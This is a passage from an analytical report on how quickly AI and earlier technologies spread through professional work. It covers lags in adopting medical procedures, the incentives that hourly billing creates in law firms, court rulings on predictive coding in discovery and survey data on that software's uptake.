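Individual practices varied widely around the average. Cholesterol screening had reached 65% about 11 years after its trial, while clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached only 20% after about 18. At those rates, screening would take 8 or 9 years to reach half of patients, and clot-dissolving drugs would take about 45. The calculation assumes that use rises at a constant rate, but new practices often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

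*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Three studies had arrived at 17 years, but only Balas and Boren followed research all the way into use. Another traced chains of citations in newborn care, and the third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Balas and Boren added together the lengths of several stages, one of which had a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range changes their estimate to 17 to 23 years.

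None of the nine procedures replaced a doctor's labour. The figure measures how long doctors took to start doing something extra that research recommended, and they might be quicker to adopt a tool that saves them time. The pace also depends on more than good evidence. Morris and colleagues cite lidocaine, a heart drug that doctors widely gave as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

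### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

The best-known case that AI will also spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the last step to take decades in work where errors are dangerous, because people, organisations and laws have to change, and they cite David's account of electricity. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

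Software needs no new infrastructure, which may help AI spread faster than electric motors did, but firms may still be slow to reorganise around it. A factory owner had to buy motors and eventually a building, whereas a lawyer can open an AI tool on the laptop she already has. The lags for solar power (56 years) and electric cars (37), compared with 4G (2), fit the idea that expensive equipment slows a technology down. But David's factories were slow to change mainly because reorganising them was costly, and a law firm that already has the laptops may still have a fee structure that discourages using AI.

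Consumer use of AI also grew faster than consumer use of earlier technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that roughly 500 million people a month were using ChatGPT by mid-2023, within a year of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that user counts make AI look more deeply embedded than it is, because a chatbot is nearly free to try while a personal computer was expensive. Their figure for working hours is now old, and forecasts should use a newer one, but the distinction between how many people use a technology and how deeply it is embedded still holds.

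The strongest argument against expecting AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can connect a tool to a firm's files, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and test the results, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. If a shortage of skills and technical labour is holding firms back, better AI will shorten the delay as well as improve the work. But AI cannot vote to change a partnership's pay system or sign off tasks reserved for licensed professionals.

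Narayanan and Kapoor have limited their claim. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that a far more general AI, if it arrived soon, would not behave like a normal technology. They wrote this before the models of 2026, so whether such an AI will arrive soon is now a more pressing question.

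Institutions also do not move at a fixed speed. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of that year. Those vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, but governments also paid in advance and ran steps in parallel that normally happen in sequence. No comparable emergency is pushing courts or medical boards to approve AI.

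The argument that institutions slow adoption is strongest for tasks that only licensed professionals may do, and weakest for work such as bookkeeping, which a small business can hand to software without permission.

### Counting the same delay twice

Of these precedents, the medical procedures are the most useful for forecasting, because their delays are measured from a published trial to widespread use. They took about 16 years on average to reach half of eligible patients, and the fastest took 8 or 9. Since software is cheap to install and AI can help introduce it, 5 to 15 years from proven automation to use in half of the eligible work seems a reasonable starting range. This is a judgement, and a forecaster might defend a range several years earlier or later.

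The range already includes some delay from institutions, because doctors' licensing, insurers' payment decisions and patients' ability to sue all affected how fast the nine procedures spread. The cross-country averages also mix causes. Comin and Mestieri use a single term for everything that limits the use of a particular technology, from interest groups that lobby against it to a lack of roads for cars, and they decline to say how much each matters. Comin and Hobijn's model includes barriers in the general cost of adoption. Because the averages are measured from invention, they also include years in which early versions were too poor or too expensive to be worth using.

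Suppose a forecaster starts with 12 years from the medical procedures, and believes that licensing, payment and liability will hold back a legal task for 6. Adding the two gives 18 years. But if the same kinds of rules caused 4 of the original 12 years, she should add only the extra 2, for a total of 14. In general,

delay = starting estimate + (delay from this profession's rules − delay from rules already in the starting estimate)

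Nobody has measured the last term. If it is between 0 and 6 years, the answer is between 12 and 18 years, and the forecast should show that whole range.

The mistake of counting regulatory delay twice is easiest to spot when a forecast has separate lines for "historical diffusion" and "regulation", and its historical examples were themselves regulated. Testing the method on past technologies can also expose it. Kidney transplants, which only licensed surgeons may perform, had the same average lag as personal computers, 14 years. Adding five years for licensing to the computer figure would have given a prediction of 19 years for transplants. The comparison is rough, since the transplant figure covers only 24 countries and a single hospital's programme can count as the technology's arrival in a country.

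A forecaster can avoid the problem by starting from technologies that faced few rules, such as office software, and adding the full allowance for the profession. But a spreadsheet mistake usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so people had less reason to be cautious about office software. AI medical devices and document-review software for lawsuits are closer precedents, because doctors and lawyers adopted them under the professional rules that now apply to newer AI.

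## Hourly billing in law firms

A forecaster who has a starting range adjusts it first for how clients pay. Most large American law firms charge by the hour, so a firm that works faster can earn less, and many people conclude that law firms will hold back from AI. The firms' spending, revenue and hours in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of that prediction.

### How lawyers came to charge by the hour

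In the early twentieth century, American lawyers usually charged by the job, and many bar associations published schedules of minimum fees. In 1958 a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) argued in a pamphlet, *The 1958 Lawyer and His 1938 Dollar*, that lawyers earned too little partly because they did not keep track of their time. Firms began recording hours to understand their costs, and later based their bills on those hours.

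In 1975, the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers' fee schedules in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*. The Goldfarbs needed a lawyer to check the title to a house they were buying, and none of the 19 who answered their letters would charge less than the schedule's 1% of the price. The Court held that this was illegal price-fixing.

Long before generative AI, people noticed that hourly billing conflicts with the use of faster tools. *The Alternative Billing Diner* (Ullrick, 2000) described hourly billing as a law firm tradition and proposed a new scheme for the "technological age".

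### What a lawyer may charge for faster work

The ABA drafts model rules of conduct for lawyers, and its ethics committee issues opinions on how to apply them. Each state decides whether to follow these opinions. For example, the Alabama State Bar's *Guidelines for billing by lawyers for professional fees, disbursements, and other expenses* (1994) adopted Formal Opinion 93-379, which the ABA issued in December 1993.

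Under Opinion 93-379, a lawyer who has agreed to charge by the hour may bill only the hours she works. If she expected a job to take ten hours and finishes it in four, she bills four. According to a summary by Spahn on the McGuireWoods website, she also can't charge two clients for the same travelling time, or profit from expenses unless the client agrees after full disclosure. She can't add a charge for efficiency without telling the client either. The D.C. Bar treated an undisclosed premium on a time-based bill as analogous to charging for hours nobody had worked.

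Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these principles to generative AI. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts for a court document may bill for those 15 minutes and for checking the draft. She normally can't bill for learning to use the tool. The ABA committee also warned that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes a job much quicker. A commentary from Thomson Reuters, which sells research and AI tools to lawyers, called the committee's discussion of fees the more concerning part of the opinion.

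Virginia has taken the opposite view on fixed fees. Its Supreme Court approved the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), under which charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not unreasonable in itself. Time is only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable, and a job may require more skill when a lawyer has to check AI output. The lawyer must still explain the fee to the client, especially if the work now takes far less time. The opinion leaves it to competition to bring fees down.

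Neither opinion stops a lawyer from agreeing a higher hourly rate with a client in advance, as long as the fee is reasonable.

### Ten hours cut to four

Suppose a contract review takes ten hours, the firm charges $600 an hour, and each hour of the lawyer's time costs the firm $250. The client pays $6,000, the firm spends $2,500, and its profit is $3,500. If AI cuts the review to four hours, the client pays $2,400, the firm spends $1,000, and its profit falls to $1,400. These figures exclude the cost of the AI tool.

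The firm can get back to a profit of $3,500 by selling all six freed hours to other clients at a profit of $350 each. Or it can raise its rate to $1,125 an hour, which would bring in a profit of $875 on each of the four hours the review now takes. The client would then pay $4,500 for the review, a quarter less than before. Under a fixed fee of $6,000, the firm's profit would be $5,000.

All this assumes the firm stops paying for the six hours it no longer needs. But firms pay most lawyers a salary, so for months or years the lawyer costs $2,500 whether she spends four hours on the review or ten.

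| Arrangement | Profit if staff costs fall with hours | Profit if salaries are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours at $600, without AI | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Four hours at $600, no freed hours resold | $1,400 | –$100 |
| Four hours at $600, three freed hours resold | $2,450 | $1,700 |
| Four hours at $600, all six freed hours resold | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| $6,000 fixed fee, no freed hours resold | $5,000 | $3,500 |
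| $6,000 fixed fee, all six freed hours resold | $7,100 | $7,100 |

With fixed salaries, the hourly firm makes a small loss on the review unless it finds other work for the lawyer. To restore its profit, it would have to raise its rate to $1,500 an hour. The client would then pay $6,000 for four hours and gain nothing from AI. In general, if a job shrinks from *H* hours to *h*, the old rate is *p* and the hourly cost is *c*, the rate that keeps the firm's profit unchanged is *c* + (*p* − *c*)·*H*/*h* when costs fall with hours, and *p*·*H*/*h* when they don't.

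A fixed fee also loses much of its advantage when salaries are fixed, because profit stays at $3,500 until the lawyer has other work. So under either kind of fee, a firm with more work than it can handle has much less to lose from AI than a firm with idle lawyers.

Firms never collect payment for all the time they record, which weakens the case for holding back on AI. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), the 184 American firms covered collected 85.6% of the value of associates' time (associates are salaried lawyers who are not partners). This share is called the realisation rate. If the shortfall consists entirely of hours that clients did not pay for, AI could remove about 1.4 of every ten recorded hours without reducing revenue. In the trials with law students, AI tools saved between 12% and 37% of the time on most tasks, so this margin would cover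 the smallest saving but less than half of the largest. The margin is smaller if some of the shortfall comes from discounted rates.

The arithmetic also assumes the client stays. A rival that uses AI could offer the same review for a fixed $4,500, spend $1,000 and make $3,500. A firm that refuses to use AI must then compare the $1,400 it could earn with AI to the nothing it earns if the client leaves. Firms can keep billing by the hour for slow work only while clients can't easily find a faster firm or can't tell which firms are faster.

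### Whether firms have held back

Corporate clients still pay law firms mostly by the hour. About 90% of the spending that Thomson Reuters tracks through Legal Tracker, software companies use to manage their legal bills, went through standard hourly arrangements. This figure leaves out most individuals and small businesses, though it is often quoted as 90% of all American legal spending.

For smaller firms, the best evidence is a set of invoices from more than 60,000 firms that use software from 8am, a billing and payments company. In the first half of 2026, 47.7% of these firms billed only by the hour and 10.3% only by flat fee (Ambrogi, 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*). The rest used both, but mostly charged by the hour.

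Yet the average firm in the Thomson Reuters sample spent 9.7% more on technology in 2025 than in 2024, when spending was already at a record. It also spent 10.5% more on knowledge management, the systems that store and search a firm's past work. These budgets cover far more than AI. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) also describes heavy investment but no change in billing.

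The Best Law Firms survey gives more direct evidence. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of firms with at least 20 lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. Firms decide for themselves what counts as full implementation, so the figures show adoption but not how much of the work AI does. Still, they are evidence against the idea that hourly billing keeps firms from starting to use AI.

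Firms have not moved towards flat fees either, although by the same arithmetic AI should push them that way, because a flat fee lets them keep more of the saving. Flat fees made up 15% of the invoices in the 8am data, down from 16% a year earlier. The share was 87.7% at traffic-law firms and 64% at immigration firms (down from 68.4%), where the work is routine and its length is predictable. It was 10% for business and corporate work and 6.7% for civil litigation. An hourly fee protects a firm when a case takes longer than expected, and AI doesn't remove that risk if the other side can still prolong the case.

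Clients also make fixed fees hard to sell. Thomson Reuters found that corporate legal departments want firms to propose new ways of charging, but firms complain that clients convert every proposal into an hourly rate and compare it with last year's.

The largest firms have earned more from almost the same number of hours. Revenue at the Am Law 100, the hundred American firms with the highest revenue, rose 13.0% in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. At the 50 of those firms in the Thomson Reuters sample, hours rose 0.1% and average rates rose about 9.3%. Together these increases would raise revenue by about 9.4%, so about 3.6 points of the growth came from elsewhere. The revenue figure, unlike the hours figure, covers all hundred firms and includes foreign offices and non-hourly fees.

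Revenue growth continued in 2026. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) credits record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that some of the demand came from AI-related work and that clients paid their bills more slowly.

None of this proves that AI raised revenue. Thomson Reuters attributes the demand in 2025 largely to tariffs, regulatory upheaval and political uncertainty. Comparing practice areas is a slightly better check, because AI does better in some than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared AI scores on Harvey's benchmark with hours at large firms in eight practices. Hours grew somewhat less between 2022 and 2025 where AI scored higher (rank correlation −0.36), but with only eight practices, that could easily be chance. Patent work, where AI did best,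 was already losing hours in 2019.

### How premium rates can rise when AI gets cheaper

Zhang and colleagues suggest why the most expensive firms might raise their prices while AI makes legal work cheaper. Their model has a premium firm, a cheaper rival and clients who decide for each matter whether their lawyers may use AI.

A client expects some benefit *b* from AI, such as a faster result, and fears a loss *ρv*, where *v* is the amount at stake and *ρ* measures how much the client worries about errors and leaks of confidential information. The client allows AI when *b* is at least *ρv*. If *b* is $2,000 and *ρ* is 0.1%, the client allows AI on matters worth up to $2 million. That includes a $500,000 supply contract, where the feared loss is $500, but not a $50 million takeover, where it is $50,000.

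Both firms then choose whether to pay for AI, which they can use only on matters where clients permit it. If the rival adopts AI and its service improves, it draws permitted work away from the premium firm. Under the model's assumptions, clients are more sensitive to price on this work than on matters where they bar AI, so the premium firm is left with clients who care less about price, and it can charge them more.

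In the version where the premium firm doesn't use AI, its most profitable markup over cost is 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the average share of work it loses for each extra dollar on its hourly rate. Suppose a one-dollar increase loses it 0.2% of the restricted work and 0.4% of the permitted work. If each kind makes up half of its hours once prices settle, the average loss is 0.3%, the markup is about $333, and a firm with costs of $250 an hour charges $583. If the rival takes enough permitted work to reduce it to a quarter of the premium firm's hours, the average loss is 0.25%, the markup is $400 and the rate is $650. The premium firm then sells fewer hours at a higher rate, though its lawyers are the same.

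Average rates can also rise without anyone raising a price. A firm that sells half its hours at $1,000 and half at $600 averages $800 an hour. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, its average rises to $867.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on holding the rival's fee fixed, which rules out a price war. If the premium firm also adopts AI, its lower costs pull its price down, and the result can go either way. Most importantly, they have no data on which clients prohibit AI, and they leave the link between high stakes, willingness to pay and bans on AI for others to test.

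The firm-level evidence fits the model loosely. Chambers Associate, a guide for law graduates, sorted 64 firms into four tiers of AI integration, and Zhang and colleagues could match 41 of them to financial data. Revenue per lawyer averaged $1.30 million in the top tier and $1.61 million in the bottom tier, so firms that charge less per lawyer appear to integrate AI more, as the model suggests they might. However, the correlation is only 0.32, and the tiers reflect associates' opinions of their firms. The top-tier firms are also bigger, averaging about 2,030 lawyers against 1,410. Larger firms can spread the cost of AI over more lawyers, which would produce the same pattern even if clients' bans had no effect.

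Companies could also bypass law firms by hiring their own lawyers. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, before generative AI, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries where more businesses use AI did not hire in-house lawyers faster. But if AI lets a legal department's existing lawyers do more, the department can take back work from its law firms without hiring anyone, and this would not show up in job counts. The data end in 2024, before the best current models were released.

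Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies have not brought more work in-house because AI still can't reliably complete long legal assignments. Their disclosed interest matters most for this claim, because their employer, micro1, publishes three of the legal benchmarks they cite, and Yang led the development of those benchmarks. They report that they reach the same conclusion using only the independent benchmarks, and the employment figures come from the Census Bureau.

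### Whether the savings reach clients

Clients say they are already sending less work to law firms. Everlaw, which sells litigation software to companies and law firms, surveyed 300 American in-house legal staff with the polling company Wakefield Research for its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026). Of those who use outside firms, 54% said that AI had led them to outsource less, and another 44% expected to rely less on firms within a year. The combined 98% who reported or expected a reduction is suspiciously close to unanimous. Respondents also wanted firms to show that AI makes them more efficient and to pass the gains on in their bills. These answers measure what clients want, and Everlaw benefits if companies believe that software can replace outside lawyers.

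Thomson Reuters reports that more than 80% of senior corporate lawyers do not require their law firms to use AI, and that most clients don't know whether or how their firms use it. A client who doesn't know that AI cut a job from ten hours to four has little reason to ask for a discount on the next one.

Clio, which sells practice-management software to law firms, found in October 2026 that AI was raising billable hours, according to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026). This would happen if lawyers filled the time they saved with other paid work, but Clio also has a commercial reason to publicise the finding.

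Clients have saved money mainly by changing firms. Standard rates at Am Law 100 firms averaged more than $1,000 an hour in 2025, against about $600 at other firms. Thomson Reuters found that clients moved routine and some moderately complex work to the cheaper firms. As a result, they paid less per hour on average than in 2024, although the average firm raised its rates by 7.3%.

If a client that paid $1,000 for every hour moved 30% of its hours to a firm charging $600, and both firms raised their rates by 7.3%, it would pay about $944 an hour on average. AI may have made the cheaper firms better able to take this work, but the shift began before generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to separate AI's effect from the earlier trend.

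### What hourly billing delays

The evidence that hourly billing delays adoption is weak. Firms that bill by the hour have bought AI tools, and the largest have rolled them out fastest. A forecaster who assumes that billing delays firms' first use of AI by several years will probably predict low use in years when surveys already show high use.

The effect of hourly billing on AI deployment depends on how much time AI saves. Firms can take a small saving out of hours they would have written off, and while demand is strong they can bill the rest for other work. The same lawyers then produce more work, which counts as deployment even though no client pays less per hour.

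Large time savings are harder to offset by raising rates. If a firm charging $600 an hour raised its rate by 9.3% a year, the pace at the Am Law 100 in 2025, it would need about seven years to reach the $1,125 that makes up for cutting ten hours to four, or about ten years after allowing for inflation of about 3%. Clients would probably object well before then. A firm that can't find enough new work therefore has a reason to keep people on steps that AI could do, such as rereading every page of a contract. The delay to deployment is likely to be longest where AI saves most of the time, the work is hard to price in advance and the client can't easily switch firms. It should be close to zero for flat-fee traffic and immigration work. No study in this area has compared hourly and fixed-fee firms doing the same task, so estimates of the size of the effect rely on judgement.

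The clearest effect of hourly billing is to delay lower prices. Rates rose at more than twice the pace of inflation in 2025, and clients who paid less per hour mostly did so by going elsewhere. Even for prices, competition may matter more than how firms bill, because a fixed-fee firm with no rivals would also keep the savings from AI.

The boom of 2025 and 2026 also made it easy for firms to use AI without losing money. Thomson Reuters had forecast that hours would be falling by the middle of 2026, but firms reported strong demand instead. How firms that bill by the hour treat AI when they have too little work for their lawyers remains untested.

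## Document-review software in litigation, 2011 to 2026

Since about 2011, law firms have had software that can spare lawyers much of the reading in large lawsuits. It threatened the firms' billable hours, and it spread slowly. It is the best-documented legal case for testing whether hourly billing holds back a tool that works.

Lawyers use document-review software in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents the other has requested. A company that receives a request collects emails and files from the employees involved, and its lawyers decide which are responsive, meaning that they fall within the request. The lawyers also pull out privileged documents, such as legal advice, which the company may withhold. Large cases can involve millions of emails, and lawyers traditionally either read everything or searched for keywords and read the results.

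### How the software sorts documents

Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review (TAR), learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample of documents and then ranks the rest. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, set out a detailed plan for using it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), a sex-discrimination case involving about three million emails.

The defendant's senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and labelled each relevant or irrelevant. A sample of that size estimates the share of relevant emails in the whole collection to within two percentage points, 95% of the time. The lawyers also labelled documents from keyword searches, including 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own search terms. The software used these labels to score the other emails from 0 to 100. In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers would read at least 500 more documents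 to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected.

A final check estimates how much the software missed. Suppose it selects 200,000 documents out of a million, and lawyers find that 100,000 of those are relevant. They then read a sample of 2,400 of the 800,000 rejected documents and find 60 relevant ones, or 2.5%, which implies that the software missed about 20,000. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, is 100,000 out of 120,000, or 83%. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably between 80% and 87%. Low recall deprives the other side of evidence. Precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is 50%, and the lower it is, the more time lawyers waste reading irrelevant documents.

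### Evidence that it worked

The most influential test is Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). They used a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents that matched mock requests. They compared two teams that used software, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, with people who had read samples of the same documents. Senior lawyers settled disagreements about relevance.

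| Request | Human reviewers | Recall: software teams | Recall: human reviewers | Precision: software teams | Precision: human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
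| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

People on the software teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. The difference in average recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision was far too large to be. Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged that 65% were plainly responsive. For example, a reviewer working on a request about football and gambling had rejected an email asking a colleague to pay his fantasy football dues.

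The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Cormack worked on Waterloo's entry, and he and Grossman chose the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat human review. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Humans Against the Machines* that average recall across all 24 of the teams' attempts was 41.4%, below the human reviewers' 59.3%. People on the two chosen teams also removed the software's mistakes before submitting their results, so the high precision was partly their work. The teams could appeal against the reviewers' decisions and won about 90% of their appeals, but the reviewers could not reply. Scaling up from samples also lowered the law students' precision on one request from 41% to 5%.

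Keeling and colleagues also objected that some of the reviewers were volunteer law students, but this cannot explain the gap in recall, because the students' recall was close to the software teams' and the worst results came from professionals. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study, cites further evidence that human reviewers are inconsistent. Seven teams of lawyers with the same instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, and the share of document groups each team marked responsive ranged from 23% to 54%.

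The critics, Keeling and colleagues, work at a large law firm, AT&T and a consultancy, and they use predictive coding in almost all their matters. In their test on more than 10 million documents, a model set to reach 75% recall had a precision of about 81%. When lawyers then read the documents it had selected, precision rose to 96% and recall fell by about 2.7 percentage points.

By 2011, skilled teams using software could match ordinary reviewers at finding responsive documents while reading a small fraction of the collection. That counts as proven automation of the first sort, but the software did not decide which documents mattered most at trial, and lawyers still checked its selections. Other teams had weak results, so buying software did not guarantee a good review.

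### What clients were paying for

RAND collected cost data from eight very large companies on 57 productions, the sets of documents that lawyers hand over. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost, compared with 19% for processing the files and 8% for collecting them. Outside law firms received most of the review spending in 45 of the 49 cases with complete figures. The companies chose the cases themselves, and RAND warns that the results do not generalise even to other large corporations.

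None of the eight companies used predictive coding for review, although an earlier study suggested it would save about 80% of lawyers' review hours. RAND listed several likely reasons. Lawyers doubted that the software could handle privileged, highly technical or small sets of documents. Law firms stood to lose income and did not want to expose clients to the risks of a new method. Perhaps most important, no judge had ruled on whether the software was acceptable.

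### What the courts allowed

Peck ruled in *Da Silva Moore* on 24 February 2012, shortly before RAND published its study. He wrote that his opinion appeared to be the first to approve computer-assisted review, and that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". He did not order anyone to use it; the two sides had already agreed that the defendant could, and were arguing about how. The defendant proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck refused to set that limit before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would leave out.

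In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it settled law that courts would let a party use the software on its own documents. An employee suing New York City later asked him to make the city use it. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed that the software was generally cheaper and better than keyword search, but declined to order it because the party handing over documents may choose any reasonable method. He added that refusing to use the software might one day become unreasonable.

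In *In re Mercedes-Benz Emissions Litigation* (2020), in the federal trial court in New Jersey, a court-appointed official found that no court had yet imposed document-review software on a party that objected. He let the carmaker's side use search terms instead but warned that he would be unsympathetic to later complaints about cost. Verga's *Can a Party Compel Another Party's Use of TAR* reports that judges have occasionally directed the software's use themselves to speed up late discovery.

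On 30 June 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California extended the same approach to generative AI in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn planned to have a language model, which needed no training set, decide which of 204,444 documents were responsive, while people checked samples. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026), the judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and refused the plaintiffs' demand for its error rates because they had not identified a specific fault in what LinkedIn handed over. The order does not bind other courts. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, observed that judges' attention is shifting from whether lawyers may use generative AI in discovery to how they use it.

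### How many lawyers use it

Every year, the news site eDiscovery Today surveys people who work in discovery. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from *3 Reasons People Avoid Using TAR in their Cases*, by the site's editor, Austin, and the latest come from eDiscovery Today (2026).

| Report | Respondents | Use it in all or most cases | Use it in very few or no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 183 | 31.1% | 32.8% |
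| 2022 | 281 | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| 2026 | 559 | 34.4% | 26.9% |

In the 2026 report, 37.4% of respondents worked for software or service providers, 30.1% for law firms, 12.3% for consultancies, 11.8% for corporations and 5.9% for government bodies. About 83% were in the United States. Austin warns that people who choose to answer a discovery survey probably use the software more than other lawyers do.

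The rise since 2022 is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size, but the rise since 2021 is not. A forecaster would see rapid growth when measuring from 2022 but almost none when measuring from 2021.

Fifteen years after Grossman and Cormack's study, only about a third of these specialists use the software in most of their cases. That looks slower than even the late end of the starting range, which was 5 to 15 years to reach half of eligible work. But the survey counts people and their cases, and a few huge cases may hold most of the documents, so the share of documents reviewed with the software could have passed half several years ago.

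ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* estimates that review's share of discovery spending fell from RAND's figure of 73% to 62% in 2025, partly because of predictive coding. The drop is only a rough measure of predictive coding's effect, because the first figure comes from 57 productions, the second comes from a model of the whole market, and the cost of collecting data from phones and chat services also grew. Total spending on review is still rising.

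### Testing the billing explanation

Austin suggests that concern about billable hours is one reason some lawyers avoid the software. If it were the main reason, people who don't bill by the hour would probably have adopted the software much sooner.

In *Hyles*, New York City planned to have its own salaried lawyers read the documents, so nobody stood to lose billable hours, yet the city still refused to use predictive coding. It cited the cost and expected that the two sides would never agree on how to train the software. Peck noted that some sellers charged more for predictive coding than for keyword search. Normally the savings in lawyers' time would more than cover the difference, but the city would have paid extra without cutting its wage bill. Salaried review therefore removes the worry about lost billable hours, but it also removes the savings that would normally justify a higher price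 for the software.

The companies in RAND's study paid their law firms' bills, so they had a strong incentive to demand cheaper review. Several were already moving the first reading of documents from their main law firms to specialist firms and other vendors. The main firms were losing those hours anyway, but usually to cheaper labour rather than software. This is some evidence against billing as the main obstacle to using the software, although the companies may have relied on the same law firms for advice about whether it was safe.

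A comparison with vendors paid per document would not settle the question either. Payment per document rewards reading each one faster, but it discourages skipping documents just as hourly billing does. If a vendor charges $1 for each document its staff read, and software cuts the reading from 225,000 documents to 45,000, the vendor's income falls from $225,000 to $45,000 unless it also charges for the software. Reviews done for a fixed price would be a better comparison, but the headline survey figures do not separate reviews by how clients paid for them.

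### Opponents, small cases and skill

Adoption stayed slow even after a court approved the software, so fear that a court would reject it cannot explain most of the delay. The fear was real at first, and the law firm Olshan told clients in 2012 that it had worried about defending the method if someone challenged it. But Ralph Losey, whose firm won the *Da Silva Moore* ruling, expected a flood of new cases and did not get one, as he wrote in National Law Review's *Explanation of the Legal Profession's Remarkably Slow Adoption of Predictive Coding* (2016).

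Disputes with opposing parties lasted longer. In *Da Silva Moore*, the defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read while training and checking the software, including irrelevant ones. Lawyers who use keyword search seldom face such demands. In 2021, Peck blamed part of the slow uptake on opponents who wanted too much involvement and overly complex checks, according to Austin. Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* describes a 2022 case in which the plaintiffs tried to impose their own search terms and software method on the defendants.

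The side that chooses the method may also have little reason to want a better one, because higher recall mainly helps the opponent, who receives more evidence. This could explain why the plaintiffs in both *Hyles* and *Mercedes-Benz* asked for the software and the defendants refused it, though neither ruling found that the defendants had this motive.

Small cases better explain the survey figures. The plan in *Da Silva Moore* required lawyers to read at least 12,300 documents to train and check the software: two samples of 2,399, the 4,000 from the plaintiffs' searches and seven rounds of 500. That was 0.4% of the three million emails in that case, but it would be more than 60% of the documents in a case with 20,000. It therefore made sense for lawyers with mostly small cases to use the software in only a few of them. Newer versions need less training, and LinkedIn's language model needed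 none.

But case size does not explain every refusal. Austin describes a case in which defendants planned to have 15 people review 225,000 documents, at a cost of $140,000 to $235,000, without any mention of predictive coding. That is about $0.60 to $1.05 a document, far below the $5 estimate in *Da Silva Moore*. Cheap human review reduces what software can save, even in a large case.

Lack of skill probably mattered as well. Losey argues that many lawyers tried predictive coding, used it badly and went back to keywords. He promotes his own method, but the 2009 exercise supports his argument, since recall ranged from under 1% to 86.5% across the teams' attempts. In *Mercedes-Benz*, the defendants said that translations, unusual acronyms and technical documents would make the software hard to train.

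Generative AI also cuts billable hours but, unlike predictive coding, needs no training set. In the 2026 survey, 17.7% of respondents used it in all or most of their cases, about half the figure for predictive coding, only three years after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that difficulty of use slowed the adoption of predictive coding more than billing did. The comparison is imperfect because respondents also use generative AI for tasks other than deciding which documents to hand over, and it may not reduce hours on some of those tasks.

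A forecaster cannot assign a number of years to each cause from the available evidence. The wait for clear permission from the courts accounts for about four years at most, from 2011 to 2015. Lost billable hours probably contributed to the rest of the delay, along with disputes with opponents, small cases and lack of skill. Because the total delay includes any effect of hourly billing, a forecaster who uses predictive coding as a precedent for newer legal AI has already counted that effect.

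## Fees and sign-off in accounting and audit

Accounting allows a comparison that law does not, because one firm may keep a shop's books, prepare a family's tax return and audit a manufacturer under different rules for each job. If licensing and sign-off cause delay, AI should take over bookkeeping first, tax preparation next and audit last.

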